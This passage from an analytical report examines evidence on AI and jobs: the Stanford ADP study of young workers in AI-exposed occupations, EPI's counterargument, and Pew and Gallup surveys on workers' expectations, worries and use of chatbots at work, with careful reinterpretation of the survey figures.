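The best-known evidence of such losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). They used records from the payroll company ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month, through June 2026, and sorted occupations into fifths by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores.

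Like Pew, the study of ADP data found no widespread job loss. Employment in the most exposed fifth of jobs grew by about 4% after November 2022, compared with 6% in the whole sample. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap. Pew's analysis, which combines all ages, could easily miss this, because people aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample.

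The gap came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, rather than from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. It was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, and young workers' employment did not show the same decline where people mostly use it to assist them. This difference is the study's strongest sign that AI is involved, but seeing it requires distinguishing replacement from assistance, which Pew's 2023 measure does not do.

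Brynjolfsson and colleagues warn against reading their results as the effect of AI, and some of their own checks weaken the case that AI is the cause. In a regression comparing the most and least exposed fifths, the shortfall for young workers was about 18 percentage points. It halved to 9 when they accounted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. Something else, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, may have hurt educated young workers. But AI itself could also have hurt them, if it is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach. The data can't separate these explanations, because exposed occupations are so often graduate occupations.

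The timing is also ambiguous. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the others early in the pandemic, then lost about 30. The first 13 points of the fall reversed that gain, and some of this reversal happened before ChatGPT was released. The remaining 17 points are harder to explain this way.

National data show a weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was 13 points in the ADP sample but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources showed similar gaps of over 20 points. The study is therefore more convincing about white-collar industries than about young workers in general.

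The Economic Policy Institute (EPI), a think tank focused on workers, is more skeptical that AI is driving the weak job market. Its *Class of 2026* compares college graduates aged 22 to 27 with people of the same age who have no degree. The graduates work in far more exposed occupations, so their unemployment should have risen faster if AI were the cause. But unemployment rose by similar amounts in both groups over the last two to three years. EPI also notes that hiring has slowed across the economy, which hurts anyone looking for a first job.

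This is a good argument against blaming AI for young people's difficulties as a whole. It is weaker against the Stanford finding, because young workers with and without degrees may have had different problems. EPI's own figures show that employment in farming, construction, installation and production has fallen by 1.5% since 2023. That category employs about a fifth of young workers without degrees but only 4% of young graduates. Losses there could have raised unemployment among non-graduates while AI reduced openings for graduates.

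## What workers expect from AI and how they use it

Pew asked about workers' expectations of AI, which exposure scores don't measure, in December 2022 and October 2024. In 2024, it also asked how people use AI in their jobs.

### Expectations in December 2022

Rainie and colleagues asked American adults about the effects of AI in the workplace over the next 20 years. Of those surveyed, 62% expected a major effect on workers generally, but only 28% expected one on themselves. Retirement explains part of this gap, but not most of it. Retired people made up 21% of the sample, and even if none of them expected a major effect on themselves, the figure for everyone else would be only about 35%.

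Among the people surveyed, 16% thought AI would help them more than hurt them, 15% thought the reverse, and 38% were not sure. Most of the others expected it to help and hurt them equally.

Kochhar broke down workers' answers by industry. In information and technology, 32% expected more help than harm, 11% expected more harm than help, and 37% expected an equal amount of each. The share expecting more help was 26% in professional, scientific and technical services, 23% in government, and 14% in hospitality, services and the arts, where four in ten were not sure.

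Workers in more exposed industries did see less risk to their jobs, as Kochhar concluded, but exposure may not be the reason. College graduates and people with high incomes were more optimistic in general, and exposed industries employ many of both. Women are more likely than men to have one of the most exposed jobs, yet only 11% of women expected AI to help them more than hurt them, compared with 22% of men. Industry is also an imprecise measure of a worker's exposure because each industry contains many kinds of work. A receptionist at a software company, for example, counts as an information and technology worker.

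### Feelings and job prospects in October 2024

Lin and Parker asked workers how they felt about the future use of AI in the workplace. About half (52%) felt worried, 36% hopeful, 33% overwhelmed and 29% excited. Workers could report more than one feeling.

These are shares of all workers, including the 17% whom Pew did not ask because they had heard nothing about AI at work. Those it did ask reported about 1.8 of the four feelings on average, since the four shares add up to 150% and 83% of workers answered. The worried and hopeful shares add up to 88%, so at least about 5% of all workers felt both.

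The unasked workers also distort comparisons between groups, because some groups have many more of them. Among workers with a bachelor's degree, 91% had heard of AI at work, compared with 76% of those with less education. The last two columns of this table divide each result by those shares:

| Feeling | Degree, % of all | No degree, % of all | Degree, % of those asked | No degree, % of those asked |
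|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 57 | 48 | about 63 | about 63 |
| Hopeful | 44 | 30 | about 48 | about 39 |
| Overwhelmed | 36 | 30 | about 40 | about 39 |
| Excited | 38 | 23 | about 42 | about 30 |

Lin and Parker report that graduates are more likely to have each of the four feelings. That is correct for all workers, but the differences in worry and overwhelm arise almost entirely because more graduates had heard of AI at work. Graduates who had heard of it were no more worried than other workers who had, but they were more hopeful and excited.

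Income shows the opposite problem. When Pew asked how AI would affect their own job opportunities in the long run, 32% of workers expected fewer, 6% expected more, 31% expected little difference and 13% were not sure. Lower-income workers were the most pessimistic, and the published figures understate how much more pessimistic they were:

| Family income | Had not heard of AI at work | Expect fewer opportunities, % of all | Expect fewer opportunities, % of those asked |
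|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 26% | 37 | about 50 |
| Middle | 17% | 33 | about 40 |
| Upper | 8% | 26 | about 28 |

The gap between lower- and upper-income workers is 11 points among all workers and about 22 points among those who answered. This is surprising given the exposure ratings, since the most exposed jobs pay more on average. Lower-income workers may have been thinking of robots, which Kochhar left out, or they may have fewer savings and qualifications to fall back on if their jobs change. The Daily Herald's *American workers are skeptical AI will help them on the job* (2025) pointed out that Pew did not ask for reasons.

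Upper-income workers were also more likely than lower-income workers to be hopeful (45% vs. 30%) and excited (39% vs. 24%). Workers with a postgraduate degree were less likely than those with only a bachelor's degree to expect fewer opportunities (24% vs. 35%). In information and technology, 16% of workers expected AI to bring them more opportunities, compared with an average of 6%.

Among people who already used AI at work, 42% expected fewer opportunities and 15% expected more, compared with 30% and 5% of other workers. But the figures for other workers include the 21% who had not heard of AI at work, while all the AI users had. Among non-users who answered, about 38% expected fewer opportunities, and the difference from 42% could be chance. The difference in the share expecting more opportunities remains large (15% vs. about 6%).

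### Why the two headlines do not make a trend

A heading in Kochhar's July 2023 report describes workers as "more hopeful than concerned" about AI's impact on their jobs, while the title of the February 2025 report describes them as "more worried than hopeful". The surveys can't show that workers changed their minds, although the two descriptions could easily give that impression.

In 2022 people had to choose between more help, more harm, an equal amount of each and "not sure". In 2024 they could choose several feelings. Someone who was both hopeful and worried would probably have answered "equally" in 2022, but would have counted as both hopeful and worried in 2024. The 2022 question also asked about the effect on the respondent over 20 years, while the 2024 question asked about AI in workplaces generally and set no period. People tend to expect larger effects on others than on themselves,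 as the 62% and 28% show, so a general question may well attract more worry.

The groups also differ. Kochhar's heading, which describes workers as more hopeful than concerned, is based on those in the more exposed industries. In information and technology, for example, 32% were optimistic and 11% were pessimistic. Among all adults in the same survey, the shares were almost equal, at 16% and 15%, so the heading would not apply to adults in general.

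The 2024 question closest to the 2022 one is about workers' own job opportunities, and 32% expected fewer while 6% expected more. Even this comparison is weak, because AI could remove tedious work without creating new openings, so the same person could reasonably expect both "more help" and "fewer opportunities".

Pew has repeated a question about attitudes toward AI, but it covers all adults and daily life rather than work. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that the share of adults more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and was 51% in 2024. Workers' opinions probably moved in the same direction, but most of that change would have happened before the October 2024 survey, and its size among workers is unknown.

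### How many workers used AI

The October 2024 survey contains several measures of use, which give very different answers:

| Measure | % of all workers |
|---|---|
| Do all or most of their work with AI | 2 |
| Do at least some of their work with AI ("AI users") | 16 |
| Have used a chatbot for work, even if rarely | 31 |
| Use a chatbot for work at least a few times a month | 16 |
| Use a chatbot for work at least a few times a week | 9 |
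| Are not AI users, but say AI could do at least some of their work | 25 |

A worker who asks ChatGPT to improve an email every few weeks has used a chatbot for work but would probably say that AI does "not much" of the job, so that person is in the 31% but not the 16%. Someone whose company uses AI to sort medical images may be an AI user without ever opening a chatbot. The two 16% figures in the table therefore describe groups that overlap but are not identical.

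Lin and Parker classify the remaining 81% of workers as non-AI users. The Daily Herald reported that about 80% of Americans generally don't use AI at work, but the figure covers only workers. Many of these "non-users" also use AI a little.

AI users tend to be younger and better educated than other workers. Among users, 73% were under 50, compared with 65% of non-users, and 51% had a bachelor's degree, compared with 39%. Still, only 20% of graduates used AI, compared with 13% of workers without a degree. Among workers under 30, 23% used a chatbot for work at least a few times a month, as did 26% of workers with a postgraduate degree.

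The 25% who said AI could do some of their work were guessing at their own exposure. Together with the AI users, they make up about 41% of workers. Non-users with a degree were twice as likely as those without one to say AI could do some of their work (44% vs. 22%), which fits Kochhar's finding that graduates have more exposed jobs. Part of this gap again comes from awareness, because Pew did not ask the 28% of non-users without a degree who had heard nothing about AI at work.

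Among workers who had never used a chatbot for work, 36% said a major reason was that they had no use for one in their job. Other major reasons were lack of interest (22%), not knowing how to use chatbots (10%) and employers not allowing them (9% of those who were not self-employed). Half of employees said their employer neither encouraged nor discouraged chatbot use, while 12% said their employer encouraged it and 8% said their employer discouraged it. In information and technology, 36% said their employer encouraged it.

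About half of workers had taken a class or other training for work in the previous year, and 24% of those who had said some of it was about AI. That is about 12% of all workers.

### What workers use chatbots for

Lin and Parker asked the 31% who had used a chatbot for work what they had used it for. As shares of all workers, even the most common uses were rare:

| Task | % of those who had used a chatbot for work | % of all workers |
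|---|---|---|
| Research or finding information | 57 | about 18 |
| Editing text | 52 | about 16 |
| Drafting text | 47 | about 15 |
| Summarizing documents or meetings | 40 | about 12 |
| Coming up with ideas | 35 | about 11 |
| Analyzing data or writing code | 27 | about 8 |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 21 | about 7 |

Chatbots seemed to help people more with the speed of their work than with its quality. Of workers who had used one, 40% found it extremely or very helpful for speed and 29% for quality. That is about 12% and 9% of all workers. Graduates were more likely than other workers to find chatbots very helpful for speed (44% vs. 34%), but almost equally likely to find them so for quality (29% vs. 28%).

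Workers who used chatbots regularly rated them more highly. Among those who used them at least a few times a month, 54% found them very helpful for working faster, compared with 25% of those who used them rarely. Practice may improve results, but people who find a tool useless also tend to stop using it, and one survey can't separate these explanations. All of these figures are workers' own impressions. Pew did not measure how long a task took or have anyone judge the finished work.

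### Growth in use since 2024

Pew repeated its main question on AI use in September 2025. Lin reports that the share of workers who used AI had risen from 16% to 21%, while the share who did all or most of their work with it stayed at 2%. The figures cover 5,010 workers, defined as in 2024, according to *About 1 in 5 U.S. workers now use AI in their job* from SSRS, the firm that conducted Pew's 2024 interviews.

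Pew used the same question and the same base both times, so the comparison is sound, and the five-point rise is too large to be due to chance. Greater awareness explains little of it. The share of workers who had heard nothing about AI at work fell from 17% to 12%, but if the proportion of aware workers who use AI had stayed the same, the share of all workers using it would have reached only 17%.

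The polling company Gallup finds much higher figures because it asks a different question. In August 2025, a month before Pew's survey, 45% of employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, as Kemp reports in *AI Use at Work Rises*. Pew's 21% is close to Gallup's figure for people who used it at least a few times a week, which was 23%. Two later articles, Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* and Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, continue the series:

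| Gallup survey | Use AI at least a few times a year | At least a few times a week | Daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter of 2025 | 40% | 19% | 8% |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 45% | 23% | 10% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 50% | 28% | 13% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 52% | 30% | 15% |

Daily use grew fastest in relative terms, nearly doubling in a year. Pew's 2024 chatbot figures therefore no longer describe current use, though they remain useful as a starting point.

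A separate Gallup study, conducted with Jobs for the Future and The Families & Workers Fund, found lower overall use of AI at work. *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that 54% of employees in that study had not used AI at work and 28% used it at least weekly. AI's benefits also appear to be uneven. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports that AI users were more likely to have good jobs already, so a difference in job satisfaction between users and non-users, for example, would be weak evidence of AI's effect.

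AI use is widespread, but it takes up a small part of the working day. The GenAI Adoption Tracker, which surveys adults aged 18 to 64, found that 45.2% of those with jobs used generative AI for work in May 2026, up from 40.7% in November 2025. It estimated that this use took up 6.3% of all work hours and saved time equal to 2.2% of them (Nordqvist, 2026, *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*). If users and non-users work equally long weeks, AI takes up about 14% of a user's hours, or five and a half hours of a 40-hour week. This helps explain how half of workers can use AI while far fewer say it does some of their work.

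Writing and research were still the main uses in Gallup's second-quarter 2026 survey, at 51% and 49% of AI users. The uses with the highest ratings were less common. Among people who used AI for coding or for automating processes, 77% said it had improved their productivity, compared with 65% of those who used it for search or research. These percentages include "somewhat positive" answers, so they are not directly comparable with Pew's 40% for speed, which excludes "somewhat helpful" answers. With those answers included, 79% of chatbot users in 2024 found chatbots helpful for speed and 72% for quality, so the surveys provide no evidence that satisfaction has risen.

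Gallup has also asked frequent AI users how it had changed their working time. They reported spending less time searching and writing, but most saw no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, 2026, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*).

### Worry about jobs since 2024

*More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up from 20% a year earlier. This is not a fall from the 32% in Pew's 2024 survey, which asked about AI reducing workers' job opportunities rather than about losing a job to any kind of technology.

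A survey by the Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group, produced a much larger figure, with two-thirds of workers expecting AI to make work worse. According to NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026), Ipsos interviewed 1,533 people in June 2026, including some only marginally attached to the workforce. The sampling looks sound, but the question is a poor measure of either job fears or working conditions. As Groundwork Collaborative describes it, one answer combined eliminating jobs with putting more pressure on workers, and the other combined saving time on repetitive tasks with help on harder ones. Neither answer fitted a worker who expected more pressure but no job losses.

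Pew's June 2026 survey asked all adults about jobs nationwide. McClain and Park report that 71% expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%, so they are now as pessimistic as people aged 30 to 64.

Young adults' general attitude to AI has changed even more, as Pew's repeated question about concern and excitement shows:

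| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 31% | 42% | 39% | 55% |
| Ages 30–49 | 34% | 48% | 47% | 51% |
| Ages 50–64 | 41% | 59% | 56% | 47% |
| Ages 65 and older | 43% | 61% | 59% | 59% |
| All adults | 37% | 52% | 51% | 52% |

Overall concern about AI has hardly changed since 2023, but only because opposite changes among age groups canceled out. Concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 points among those aged 50 to 64. McClain and Park emphasize the rise among the young, but the fall among people late in their careers deserves as much attention. Some of them may have become used to AI or expect to retire before it affects them much.

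In 2024, workers under 30 were the age group most likely to use chatbots regularly at work. They were also the most likely to feel overwhelmed by the prospect of AI there (40%, compared with about 30% of older workers), so lack of familiarity is unlikely to explain young people's concern.

Park (2026) reports in *The Gender Gap in AI* that men and women are now equally likely to use chatbots, although men use them more often and women are more skeptical of AI's effect on their lives. The survey, from February 2026, covered use for any purpose. In 2024 Pew had asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, but in 2026 it asked whether people "ever use" them. The new wording could exclude someone who tried a chatbot once and stopped, so the rise in use among all adults, from a third to about half, may be slightly understated.

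Men and women were already about equally likely to use AI at all in their work in October 2024, when men made up 53% of both users and non-users.
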